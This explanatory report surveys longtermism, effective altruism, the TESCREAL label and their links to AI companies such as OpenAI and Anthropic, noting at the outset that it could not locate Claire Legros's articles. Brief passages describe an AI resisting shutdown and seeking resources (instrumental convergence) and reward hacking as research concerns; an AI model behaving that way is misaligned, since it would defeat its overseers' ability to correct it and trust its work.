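# Claire Legros on longtermism, effective altruism and the ideologies of Silicon Valley

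## Claire Legros's articles in Le Monde and the people they quote

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future should be one of our main moral priorities. It gained support within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Since 2022, journalists have treated both as part of the thinking behind Silicon Valley and the artificial intelligence industry.

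Claire Legros is a journalist at the French daily Le Monde. Searches in French and English found no articles by her on longtermism, effective altruism or the ideologies of Silicon Valley. The searches also returned no pages from Le Monde's website, so she may well have written some, but this report can't reliably describe what she argued or whom she quoted. The closest article found from the same newspaper is by her colleague Alexandre Piquard. It was published in June 2023, after events over the previous ten months had brought these ideas into the news.

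### The ideas in brief

The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill coined the name "longtermism" in 2017, according to The Conversation. Effective altruists had become known for comparing charities, asking for instance how many lives a donation for malaria nets would save. Longtermists ask the same kind of question about people who do not exist yet. If those people matter as much as the living, and there could be a huge number of them, reducing even a small chance of human extinction may do more good than almost anything else.

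Longtermists therefore give great importance to existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The term comes from Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford until the university closed it in 2024. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary, a severe critic, says longtermists believe humanity is at a crossroads where it may either destroy itself or go on to a glorious future, perhaps lasting trillions of years, with descendants who settle other planets and may be digital. She says the threats they think most probable are engineered pathogens and AI "unaligned with liberal values". That description of the AI threat is narrower than the usual worry, which is that AI could pursue goals its makers did not intend and cannot correct, whatever the makers' politics.

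Crary's crossroads is useful for reading the press coverage because the same philosophy contains both a great hope and a great fear, and a reporter who hears about only one of them can get a rather different impression of it.

### From a bestseller to the extinction warnings

MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future* in August 2022. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, had defended a longtermist position in a well-reviewed book two years earlier, but MacAskill's book came out with heavy publicity and an endorsement from Elon Musk.

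Three months later, on 11 November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy after customers rushed to withdraw deposits that it could not repay. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's most prominent backers and the best-known example of "earning to give", the practice of taking a lucrative job in order to donate the proceeds. Bankman-Fried had learned of the idea from MacAskill as a student. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023. His fraud gave reporters a reason to ask how a small circle of philosophers had come to have a crypto billionaire for a patron, though it is no argument against the view that future people matter.

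OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy filing. Millions of people were soon using the kind of system that Bostrom and others had worried about in the abstract. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Musk had helped to fund, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed it, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

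This last step probably mattered most to the general press. Philosophers had been writing about human extinction for twenty years, but their work had rarely made the front pages. Now the people building the technology were giving the warning, and readers could reasonably want to know where those people had got their ideas.

### Piquard on the return of utopias

Two weeks after the statement, on 13 June 2023, Le Monde published Alexandre Piquard's *Derrière l’intelligence artificielle, le retour d’utopies technologiques* ("Behind artificial intelligence, the return of technological utopias"). It argues in its standfirst that the technology industry had been on the defensive for some time, and that leaders such as Altman and Musk were now returning to a promethean, even messianic tone. It traces their ideas to movements such as longtermism and transhumanism, the view that people should use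 technology to extend human capacities and lifespans beyond their present limits.

The newspaper itself uses the words "Promethean" and "messianic", but the standfirst attributes the judgement that the ideas are dangerous to "les voix critiques" (the critical voices). The people Piquard cites include Marcy Darnovsky, then head of the Center for Genetics and Society, a Californian organisation that campaigns against the genetic modification of future children. Her inclusion fits the article's interest in transhumanism, since transhumanists sought to alter the human body long before chatbots worked well.

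Piquard opens with a speech Altman gave in Toronto on 15 May. Altman said that people had lost their optimism about the future, sometimes for good reasons, and that everyone had a duty to revive it. The only way he knew to do that, he said, was to use technology to create abundance. He was in the middle of a world tour that Piquard compares to a head of state's, with stops in Brussels, Rio, London, Tokyo and Paris, where President Emmanuel Macron received him at the Élysée.

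The Toronto passage does not mention extinction, but Altman signed the extinction warning fifteen days after giving the speech. One may suspect salesmanship in both, as some critics did, but the two positions are at least consistent, since someone who believes AI could bring unprecedented abundance has good reason to think it powerful enough to go catastrophically wrong. The speech is weak evidence of where Altman got his beliefs, though. Optimism about technology and abundance is much older than longtermism, and a businessman can hold it without having read Bostrom or MacAskill. Showing that the philosophy shaped the companies would require firmer links, such as money, staff or founding documents.

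### The same philosophy as a source of fear

Agence France-Presse, the French news agency, reported on longtermism on 30 August 2023 in an article that the Malaysian newspaper The Star carried as *The fight over a ‘dangerous’ ideology shaping AI debate* (2023). The article describes longtermism as Silicon Valley's favourite philosophy and one that has helped frame the AI debate around human extinction. Critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already does, including data theft and biased algorithms.

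The main critic AFP quotes is Émile Torres, a former longtermist who turned against the movement. Torres told the agency that longtermism rests on the kind of principles that people have used to justify mass murder and genocide. Torres is objecting to a pattern of reasoning in which a large enough future good can excuse almost any present harm, but does not accuse longtermists of planning atrocities. Whether longtermists are committed to that reasoning depends on the details of their ethics.

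Torres has also done much to shape how journalists group these movements. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL, which groups longtermism and effective altruism with transhumanism and four related movements. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critique of the label, concedes that the term was beginning to go mainstream.

AFP's own grouping is loose in places. Its report describes transhumanism and effective altruism as ideologies "linked" to longtermism, with great influence in universities from Oxford to Stanford and across the technology sector. It then mentions the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, who had invested in life-extension companies. Those investments may connect them with transhumanism, but they don't make either man a longtermist. Andreessen soon made his distance from the movement clear in an October 2023 manifesto, where he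 listed "existential risk" among the ideas he regarded as enemies of technological progress.

### Later French writing

French-language interest in the subject continued after the first wave of alarm about ChatGPT, and some of it shifted from the beliefs of a few entrepreneurs to the conduct of governments. Benjamin Pajot's study for the French Institute of International Relations, Ifri (2025), examines technological solutionism, the habit of treating social and political problems as if technology could solve them. Pajot traces it to Silicon Valley but also finds it in the security and health policies of Western states, and even in the action plans of international organisations. He thinks it is spreading at the expense of the public interest, beginning with the environment and civil liberties. If he is right, governments can adopt this outlook without knowing about longtermism.

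Journals have continued to cover effective altruism as a subject in its own right. In June 2026, the foresight review Futuribles published *Effective Altruism: From Philanthropy to Technological Governance* (2026). On 27 November, the journal Le Grand Continent published Puel's *Qu'est-ce que l'altruisme efficace ?* (2026), a long explainer that introduces effective altruism to French readers as the most influential and least known philosophy of the AI revolution.

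## Longtermism and effective altruism: the argument and the objections

### From poverty to the far future

Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded the charity Giving What We Can in 2009 and gave effective altruism its name two years later. They drew a good deal on Peter Singer, who had argued in 1972 that a child dying far away has as strong a claim on our help as a child drowning in front of us. The movement's first priorities, poverty in the global South and the treatment of animals in factory farms, followed fairly directly. In *L'Industrie du bien*, a long French study of the movement, Estiva Reus (2019) places it entirely within utilitarian ethics, which judges actions by how much wellbeing they produce.

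Singer argued that distance in space is no reason to care less, and longtermists extend the argument to distance in time. The philosopher Katie Steele, writing in The Conversation, presents both steps as one demand for impartiality. This helps explain how people who began with mosquito nets could take up AI research without thinking they had changed their principles.

Alice Crary called longtermism an outgrowth of effective altruism in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, but she now argues that longtermism came first. In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary (2026) traces it to Silicon Valley's transhumanists. Nick Bostrom joined one of their email lists as a graduate student, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and in 2003 published "Astronomical Waste", a utilitarian case for making the reduction of existential risk our top moral priority.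 Ord was working with Bostrom by 2006, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the phrase "effective altruism" in a blog post in 2007.

Bostrom's argument is older than the movement that made it famous, as these dates show. The dates are not evidence that Ord and MacAskill cared about malaria because of AI, and an argument's origins don't affect whether it is sound. The history is more useful for explaining why technology investors found the argument appealing.

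### A priority, or the priority

Almost everyone thinks future generations matter at least somewhat, and environmentalists and peace activists have long appealed to them, as Steele points out. A voter can want to leave a stable climate to the next century without being a longtermist. MacAskill's longtermism is the view that the long-term future is *a* key moral priority of our time, which leaves room for others. Strong longtermism is more demanding because it treats the long-term future as *the* key priority. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill introduced it, according to the EA Forum, the movement's online discussion site.

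In *Summary*, a short account of their paper, Thornley separates a claim about value from a claim about duty. The claim about value is that effects in the far future matter most to how good an action is, even if "far" means only more than a hundred years away. The claim about duty needs the further premise that if some actions have much better effects than all others, require comparatively little sacrifice from us and violate no serious moral constraint, we should perform one of them. Critics often overlook the last two conditions. Someone who accepts the claim about value can still hold that it is wrong to kill one person for the sake of a trillion.

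### The three premises

The usual argument for longtermism runs as follows:

1. Future people matter morally.
2. Most people who will ever live may live in the future.
3. People alive today can predictably affect whether those people exist and how well they live.

Democracy Journal's review of *What We Owe the Future* treats the first two premises as unassailable and only the third as needing defence. This accepts the first a little too quickly. It is easy to agree that future people matter to *some* degree, but the argument also needs their weight not to shrink much with time. If we discounted lives by 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now would count for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today, and the far future would hardly matter. MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) reject any such discount in *The moral case for long-term thinking*, arguing that an event's importance does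 not depend on when it happens. This seems right about suffering, but a reader who thinks we owe more to our own generation, as parents owe more to their own children, may still disagree.

To support the second premise, Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, compare the 5,000 years of recorded history with the time that may remain. Humanity would have over 200,000 years left if it lasted as long as a typical mammalian species, and the Earth may stay habitable for a billion. They calculate that ten billion lives per century over a billion years, or ten million centuries, would make 10<sup>17</sup> lives. Even a 0.1% chance of humanity lasting that long gives an expected 10<sup>14</sup> lives, or 100 trillion. They think the true expectation is far higher, at least 10<sup>24</sup>, because people might settle space or create digital minds.

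The third premise rests on the idea of a persistent state. The effects of most of our actions fade, but extinction lasts and, with luck, so does survival. Moving the world from one of these states to the other would therefore make a difference for as long as the new state lasts. Greaves and MacAskill add that the development of artificial superintelligence could have similarly lasting effects.

### What the arithmetic depends on

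Suppose that 80 trillion people will live if humanity avoids extinction in the near future, and that a project reduces the risk of extinction by one in a million. This illustration is not from Legros, but the 80 trillion figure is MacAskill's, from an interview that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *William MacAskill*. Expected value is the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability, so the project is worth 80 million expected lives. A rival project that is certain to save 1,000 people is worth 1,000 expected lives, so by this measure the first project is 80,000 times better.

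Bostrom (2013) holds in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that many theories of value lead to this kind of result. Thorstad replies in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that published estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are inflated. One error is to overlook that if humanity survives this century, it must also survive the next. If every later century carries a 10% risk of extinction, humanity lasts about ten more centuries on average. With ten billion people born in each, the future holds about 100 billion people, and the project is worth 100,000 expected lives instead of 80 million.

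That is still more than 1,000. Even if we ignore future people altogether, a one-in-a-million cut in the risk to the eight billion people now alive is worth 8,000 expected lives. The size and direction of the project's effect matter more. If it lowers the risk by one in a trillion, it is worth 80 lives, and if it is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it, it is worth nothing.

The illustration also leaves out cost, which matters a great deal. Greaves and MacAskill estimate how many expected lives $100 would buy if 10<sup>24</sup> people are still to come. The right-hand column below shows their estimates redone with 10<sup>14</sup>, the cautious figure from the calculation above.

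| Use of $100 | Expected lives if 10<sup>24</sup> people are to come | Expected lives if 10<sup>14</sup> are |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 0.018 |
| Making superintelligence safe | 1 trillion | 100 |
| Best charities for people alive now | 0.025 | 0.025 |

With the smaller future, asteroid detection and pandemic preparation are both less cost-effective than ordinary charity. The comparison is a bit unfair, because pandemic work would also save people in outbreaks far short of extinction, and the best charities couldn't spend hundreds of billions of dollars as effectively as they spend money now. Only AI still does better than ordinary charity, by a wide margin, but that entry in the table has the least evidence behind it. It assumes that $1 billion buys a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Astronomers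 can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence.

### Can we foresee effects so far ahead?

The philosopher Arif Ahmed (2022) compares us to the time traveller in Ray Bradbury's story, whose small misstep in the age of dinosaurs changes the present. He argues that our own small acts could change the distant future in ways we can't predict. Failing to stop at a traffic light might spare a fly whose descendants carry a pandemic to Europe in 500 years, or it might prevent a pandemic. In *Dreaming in millennia*, the historian Roland Wenzlhuemer makes a related objection about the choice between mosquito nets and AI safety, arguing that longtermists have no way to connect a donation now with its consequences over thousands of years.

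The natural reply is that the fly gives us no reason to act either way, since we have no idea whether sparing it helps or harms. Extinction is different because we know that if an asteroid kills everyone in 2100, nobody will be alive in the year 5000, even though we can't predict what people would otherwise be doing then. Greaves and MacAskill examine five versions of the worry about what philosophers call cluelessness and conclude that none defeats their argument.

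I think most readers will agree that this is convincing for asteroids, but it is much less so for AI. A donor who pays for safety research may make a dangerous system safer, or may make it useful enough to sell sooner. As Steele says, the important question is whether we can predict how our actions change the probability of a threat, and we can't learn that from a vivid description of the threat. She suggests that building solidarity and stronger institutions might prepare the world better for surprises than projects aimed at particular dangers. Longtermists can accept this, since some already defend a "broad" longtermism that includes promoting global cooperation.

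According to Crary, Singer doubts that we live at a uniquely important moment and argues that helping people escape poverty and get an education is about as likely as anything else to improve the future. This help will have been worth giving even if the moment turns out not to be special. That makes it an attractive hedge, but it doesn't address the risk of an engineered virus.

### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

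Suppose we could either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10<sup>18</sup>. The gamble would save a million lives in expectation, but most of us would think it irrational to take it. Philosophers call the willingness to take such gambles fanaticism, and Greaves and MacAskill regard the charge of fanaticism as one of the most pressing objections to their view.

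One of their replies is that refusing to be fanatical also has uncomfortable consequences. If we could save the 1,000 lives for certain, it would be hard to turn down a swap that multiplied the number saved by ten and cut the chance of success by one hundredth. The next swap, on the same terms, looks just as good, but after about 2,750 of them the chance has fallen to one in a trillion. To avoid ending up there, we must either refuse a swap that looks like a clear improvement or deny that a long series of improvements leaves us better off. Still, plenty of people will find it easier to believe that one of the swaps is a mistake than that they should accept the final gamble.

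Their other reply is that the relevant probabilities aren't so small. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at one in ten. But a donor needs to know how much a donation reduces that risk. Under the assumption in the table, a $1 billion programme has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing catastrophe, and people take precautions against smaller risks than that. A single donor's $100 pays for one ten-millionth of the programme, which amounts to a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing catastrophe. Whether longtermists are fanatics depends partly on whether we judge the programme or the donation. A single vote is also very unlikely to decide an election, and we don't usually call voters fanatics.

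### Does it wrong anyone never to be born?

If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later never exist, so it is hard to say who has a complaint. Many philosophers think we should make people happy but have no duty to create more happy people. Crary calls this the "intuition of neutrality", the idea that adding a person to the world is in itself neither good nor bad. On that view, most of the 80 million expected lives in the example are left out of the calculation.

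Greaves and MacAskill concede that extinction would then be less of a loss. They answer that we can also improve the lives of people who will exist whatever we do, for example by making sure that a superintelligence doesn't lock in a cruel social order. Preventing many miserable lives is important on any plausible moral view. That seems correct, but the argument no longer depends on the value of survival. The longtermist now has to predict that choices about AI made today will still shape how people live centuries from now.

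Those who do count extra happy lives as a gain face a different problem. Suppose one world has ten billion people, each with a wellbeing of 100, for a total of one trillion. A second world has two trillion people, each with a wellbeing of 1, for a total of two trillion, though their lives are barely worth living. If a larger total is better, the second world is better. Derek Parfit, who taught MacAskill, named this the repugnant conclusion.

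*Jusqu'au bout de l'humain*, Brad Tabas's article in the French journal *Terrain*, makes the repugnant conclusion central to a critique of plans to settle space. MacAskill has written that the conclusion is less repugnant than it first appears. Tabas replies that with the numbers promised, up to 10<sup>58</sup> people by one estimate, the argument would still hold even if all those people led the worst lives imaginable. This is a mistake, because lives that contain more bad than good lower the total, so adding more of them makes the outcome worse. Tabas has a stronger objection in asking what the lives would be like. After NASA's study of Scott Kelly, who spent a year on the International Space Station, one of the scientists involved argued that people would need protection built into their bodies just to survive a trip to Mars. Nobody can be confident that a vast population living in space,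 or inside computers, would be glad to exist. Yet the prospect of that population put asteroids and pandemics ahead of ordinary charity in the table.

### Torres on present suffering

Émile Torres made an early and influential case against longtermism in the Current Affairs essay *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*. Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill in front of two buttons, one that saves a million living people and another that slightly raises the probability that 10<sup>14</sup> people will come into existence. Torres says the buttons are equally good by their arithmetic, so they would have to toss a coin.

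Much of the essay's force comes from quotation. In one passage Greaves and MacAskill describe short-run effects as "little more than tie-breakers". Bostrom calls the worst disasters in history, which would include the world wars, "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole, and warns against frittering money away on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis suggests that saving a life in a rich country may matter substantially more than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries are more productive and innovative. Torres notes that Ord puts the chance of climate change causing an existential catastrophe at one in 1,000, a hundredth of his figure for AI. If only existential risks really count, a climate disaster that kills many people but spares the species will be a low priority.

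Longtermists have a fair answer to the charge that their view permits atrocities, because their claim about duty excludes actions that violate serious moral constraints. That answer doesn't address the neglect of people alive today, since a donor who moves money from malaria to AI violates no constraint but leaves someone unprotected. MacAskill replies that helping present people and helping future people often coincide. Replacing fossil fuels, for instance, prevents deaths from air pollution now and protects the climate later. The two aims do often coincide, but it would be surprising if they always did, and when they conflict, strong longtermism favours the future.

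Beckstead's passage is more awkward for longtermists than they tend to admit. Once the long-run effects of saving someone count for more than the life itself, comparisons of this kind are hard to avoid. Beckstead does say that the two lives are about equally important by ordinary humanitarian standards, and his conclusion holds only "other things being equal". The best defence is probably to borrow from Ahmed and say that nobody knows what effects saving one life rather than another will have over a thousand years.

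Some longtermists have also moved away from Bostrom's early position that reducing existential risk should be priorities one to four. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, accepts strong longtermism for the sake of argument and concludes that many other interventions rival reducing existential risk in expected value. Torres's criticism, meanwhile, has become harsher. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls effective altruism as a whole "a dangerous cult". That accusation is about how a community behaves, and population ethics can't settle it.

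### Crary on institutions and donors

Crary's objection would stand even if every number above were correct. Effective altruists try to compare outcomes from what utilitarians call the point of view of the universe, without favouring any person or place. She thinks they can't see injustice at all from this point of view, because understanding why a group is poor or threatened requires knowing its history and who benefits from the present arrangement, and a measure of wellbeing contains neither. As a result, she argues, effective altruists pick interventions that work within existing institutions and don't try to change the ones that keep producing the suffering.

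Her main example is climate change. MacAskill and Ord discuss clean energy, geoengineering and international agreements on emissions, all of which fit the current economic system, but in her view they never really acknowledge that this system may have to change. She connects this omission to the movement's funding. A movement with wealthy donors has little incentive to question how they got rich. Before FTX collapsed, its charitable fund had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, MacAskill's main organisation, and $15 million to another that he advised.

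Crary (2026) now puts the point about donors first. In *This House Believes that Modern Philanthropy is a Tool for Reputation Laundering*, a speech to the Oxford Union in March, she compares AI companies that promise to protect humanity with oil companies that pay to save polar bears. She argues that longtermism serves both people who fear advanced AI and people who want to race towards it, since both can present their work as humanity's greatest project. This is a good observation, but it weakens the charge against the philosophy. If two camps draw opposite conclusions from the same moral view, the disagreement must come from what they believe about AI. Longtermism also gives anyone who thinks a technology might end humanity a strong reason to stop building it.

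In her April talk she also doubts that language models will become agents. If she were right, the argument in the AI row of the table would be much weaker. She defines agency as the capacity to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it, which is a demanding standard. In the everyday sense, models already work as agents on software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

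Other writers share her suspicion but few of her premises. In *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, the development economist Scharpf (2026) objects that effective altruists did not invent cost-effective giving. *L'opium des puissants* (Orlowski, 2026), published in the French magazine *Causeur*, mocks a "néo-morale Excel" (a new spreadsheet morality) that would let a child die to save a Picasso if the proceeds went to charity. The example is a fair test of whether someone would maximise the good without moral limits, but it is a weaker objection to longtermists who accept the moral constraints that Greaves and MacAskill build into their argument.

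French readers can also find an equally harsh defence of effective altruism. The website *L'Amorce* published François Jaquet's translation of a review by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell of *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, a collection of critical essays to which Crary contributed. Chappell mainly complains that the contributors list the harms that effective altruism does to social justice activists, who lose funding to it, but never seriously weigh them against the benefits to the people and animals it helps. Crary writes that effective altruists could finally do a bit of good if they abandoned their principles. Chappell replies that this apparently counts saving children from malaria as no good at all. He does praise one chapter for offering the kind of evidence about consequences that he wants from the rest. It argues that campaigns for cage-free eggs may backfire in India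 by leading shoppers to overlook traditional farms, where hens roam freely.

Chappell also maintains that nothing in effective altruism rules out radical politics. If a revolution had a small chance of doing enormous good, an effective altruist could back it for the same reason they support work on existential risk. He doubts that the revolution would do much good. Crary had already rejected a similar reply in 2023, arguing that people who try to view society from no particular standpoint will misjudge what a movement for justice is fighting for. Chappell is right that critics who want money moved away from malaria nets should explain who would be better off. But as Crary points out, the answer depends on what we agree to measure, and a donor who counts only deaths averted will never find out whether the people helped have gained any power over their own lives.

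## The TESCREAL label, technological solutionism and influence on AI companies

Crary and Chappell disagree about whether effective altruists reason well. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres focus more on how such ideas have affected the technology industry. In April 2024 they published a paper in the journal First Monday about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or outperform people at most intellectual work. They trace the race to seven ideologies, which they group under the acronym TESCREAL, and argue that all seven descend from eugenics.

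### Seven ideologies and a shared ancestor

Three of the seven are transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Ozy Brennan, who criticises the label in Asterisk, defines the other four roughly as follows:

- **Extropianism:** humanity should settle space and create, or become, many kinds of "posthuman" mind.
- **Singularitarianism:** people will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium term.
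- **Cosmism:** nearly the same as extropianism.
- **Rationalism:** a community, founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose members try to form true beliefs and make better decisions.

The TESCREAL label mixes beliefs with communities. Singularitarians, by definition, expect superhuman AI, but someone can take part in the rationalist or effective altruist communities for years without accepting any particular forecast.

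In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) reports Gebru and Torres's account that twentieth-century eugenicists first developed transhumanism and the other six ideologies formed around it. The early eugenicists wanted to control who had children. In the 1990s a second wave hoped to improve people within a single generation through genetic engineering, and its supporters said they had left the old prejudices behind. Gebru and Torres doubt this, citing the movement's preoccupation with IQ and its support for Charles Murray, whose work they regard as scientific racism. On a web page also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they say that racism, classism, ableism and sexism remain widespread in the movement to build AGI.

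They also find the same people, including Musk and Altman, in several of the groups, and the same story about the future, in which AGI brings paradise if it has the right values and doom if it doesn't. They concede that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views, but maintain that the ideologies still drive the race to build it.

One of their objections is about engineering and doesn't depend on any link to eugenics. They argue that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody has specified what it should and shouldn't do. They would rather see researchers build systems with a defined purpose.

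### Why ancestry doesn't settle the question

Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression. Researchers routinely use those methods to study racial bias in algorithms. Distrusting their results because of Galton's politics would be an example of the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of where it came from.

The origins of a claim can still affect how much we should trust the people who make it. If investors believe AGI is close because they all read the same few authors, or because they stand to profit, their agreement is poor evidence that they are right. If discriminatory attitudes persist in AI companies, that matters a great deal, but evidence about hiring, data and products would show it better than a history of the companies' ideas.

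The usual argument for AI risk is that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to keep itself running and acquire resources, since both would help it succeed, and it might therefore resist people who tried to switch it off. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the argument and considers what follows for longtermism if it fails. Many longtermists regard AI as the leading existential risk of the century, so doubts about that risk would make poverty, global health and climate change more attractive causes by comparison. A critic who wants to move money away from AI safety could achieve more by challenging this argument than by tracing transhumanism to the eugenicists.

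### The quarrel over acceleration

Brennan mainly objects that the TESCREAL label groups together people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to build an AGI that won't wipe out humanity, and wants an indefinite pause in AI research. Marc Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that people who delay it are responsible for deaths.

Brennan finds some use in the label. The two men share assumptions that would puzzle an outsider, such as that human minds are nothing special and that intelligences descended from us should spread across the stars. Similarly, Republicans and Democrats disagree about most things, but a medieval peasant would notice that both believe in elections. Brennan thinks Torres wrongly treats the assumptions behind a discussion as beliefs that everyone in it holds. For example, an effective altruist may well worry about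 advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the hardest case for the label. Its adherents want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose slowing it for safety. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, who posted as "Beff Jezos", puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at zero or nearly zero. He bases his ethics on thermodynamics. Living things turn usable energy into unusable energy, companies do it faster, and a civilisation spread across galaxies would do it faster still, so Verdon concludes that building one is the "will of the universe". Torres points out in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that the universe's tendency towards disorder doesn't imply that we ought to speed it up.

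Torres nonetheless calls the conflict between accelerationists and longtermists a "family dispute". On a map of ideologies five feet across, Torres writes, the two would be about an inch apart, and AI ethics, the study of harms such as bias and worker exploitation, would be three feet from both. Both camps want a vast population, settlements in space and possibly nonbiological descendants. Yudkowsky's own institute was founded in 2000 to accelerate progress towards AI. Andreessen described himself as a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile for a while, as Torres (2023) notes in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, though he may have been teasing his critics.

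This is the best answer to Brennan, and it works for the distant future. But if a parliament voted next week on whether to halt the training of more powerful models, Yudkowsky would vote yes and Andreessen no. According to Brennan, Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and so would vote with Yudkowsky. On the most urgent question, then, Torres is much closer to Yudkowsky than Andreessen is, even though Torres invented the TESCREAL label and uses it to criticise both men.

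### Technological solutionism

Andreessen argues for developing AI quickly mainly because it could save lives. He lists deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, and says that slowing AI down would let such people die, which he calls a form of murder. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats this as a longtermist obligation. That seems wrong, because the victims he has in mind could be alive today, and wanting to save them doesn't require an argument about trillions of future people.

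A better name for this attitude is technological solutionism. Evgeny Morozov, a Belarusian-born critic of the technology industry, popularised the term in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). He argues that solutionists recast complicated social situations as neat problems for a computer, often before anyone has asked whether they are problems of that kind. He gives the example of BinCam, an experimental dustbin that photographed people's rubbish and posted the pictures on Facebook so that social pressure would make them recycle. It may have worked, but people who recycle to impress their friends may never ask why there is so much packaging.

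Solutionism is about means and longtermism is about whose interests count, so a person can hold either view without the other. A mayor who buys software to predict crime may be a solutionist without ever thinking about the far future. Yudkowsky cares about the far future but is no solutionist, since he wants AI development stopped.

The two combine in the hope that a well-behaved AGI would end hunger or stop climate change. Jaiswal objects that these problems don't persist for lack of intelligence, and that solving them takes collaboration and systemic change. The history of smallpox gives this some support. Edward Jenner had a vaccine in 1796, but the disease survived until a worldwide campaign eradicated it in the 1970s, though that campaign also depended on having a vaccine.

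### Money and staff for AI safety

Public records show that effective altruists helped pay for AI safety research. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the movement and now renamed Coefficient Giving, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy also gave more than $5 million to the Center for AI Safety in 2022, the year before the centre published its one-sentence statement on extinction. Hundreds of scientists signed that statement, many of whom had no connection with the funder, and the grant doesn't explain why they signed.

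The influence on the research itself is harder to measure. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and describes effective altruism as a heavy influence on the field's course. It connects their thought experiments with practical problems from a well-known 2016 research agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One of these is reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing the job. The connection is plausible, but an engineer who has never read Yudkowsky can discover reward hacking by watching a program cheat at a video game.

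### Anthropic's founders and early investors

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 over how to run an AI company given the technology's pace and risks, according to Drew in The Information, and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. In May 2021 the company announced a $124 million round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on existential risk. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, also took part. In April 2022 the company announced a $580 million round led by Sam Bankman-Fried. FTX supplied about $500 million of it, or roughly 70% of the total for the two rounds.

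The links continued after FTX collapsed. In 2023 Anthropic described a trust with the power to elect some of its directors. Zach Robinson, one of the first five trustees, was then running Effective Ventures US, the legal home of several effective altruist organisations.

It is less clear that the investors changed any decisions. Dario Amodei has said that Bankman-Fried received shares without voting rights. In September 2023, Amazon promised to invest up to $4 billion, more than five times the total of the two early rounds. Daniela Amodei, who is married to Karnofsky, has said that she doesn't identify with the term "effective altruism".

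The company's published commitments are more revealing than its list of investors. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised stricter safeguards as its models became capable of greater harm, and other developers later published similar frameworks. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on Gebru and Torres's work, argues that the AI safety movement's concern with catastrophe shaped these documents. That is probably true, but a company doesn't need longtermism to worry about helping someone build a biological weapon, which could kill millions of people who are alive now.

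### Why OpenAI's board dismissed Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and took him back within a week. Many journalists presented the affair as a fight between effective altruists who wanted to slow AI down and accelerationists who didn't. Two of the four directors who voted to remove him had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures in Britain.

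They gave more ordinary reasons. The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", as Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and the third of the four, had already sent the independent directors a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. He confirms in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* that this was his view at the time. The memo makes it hard to believe that the directors invented the complaint about honesty afterwards to cover a philosophical quarrel.

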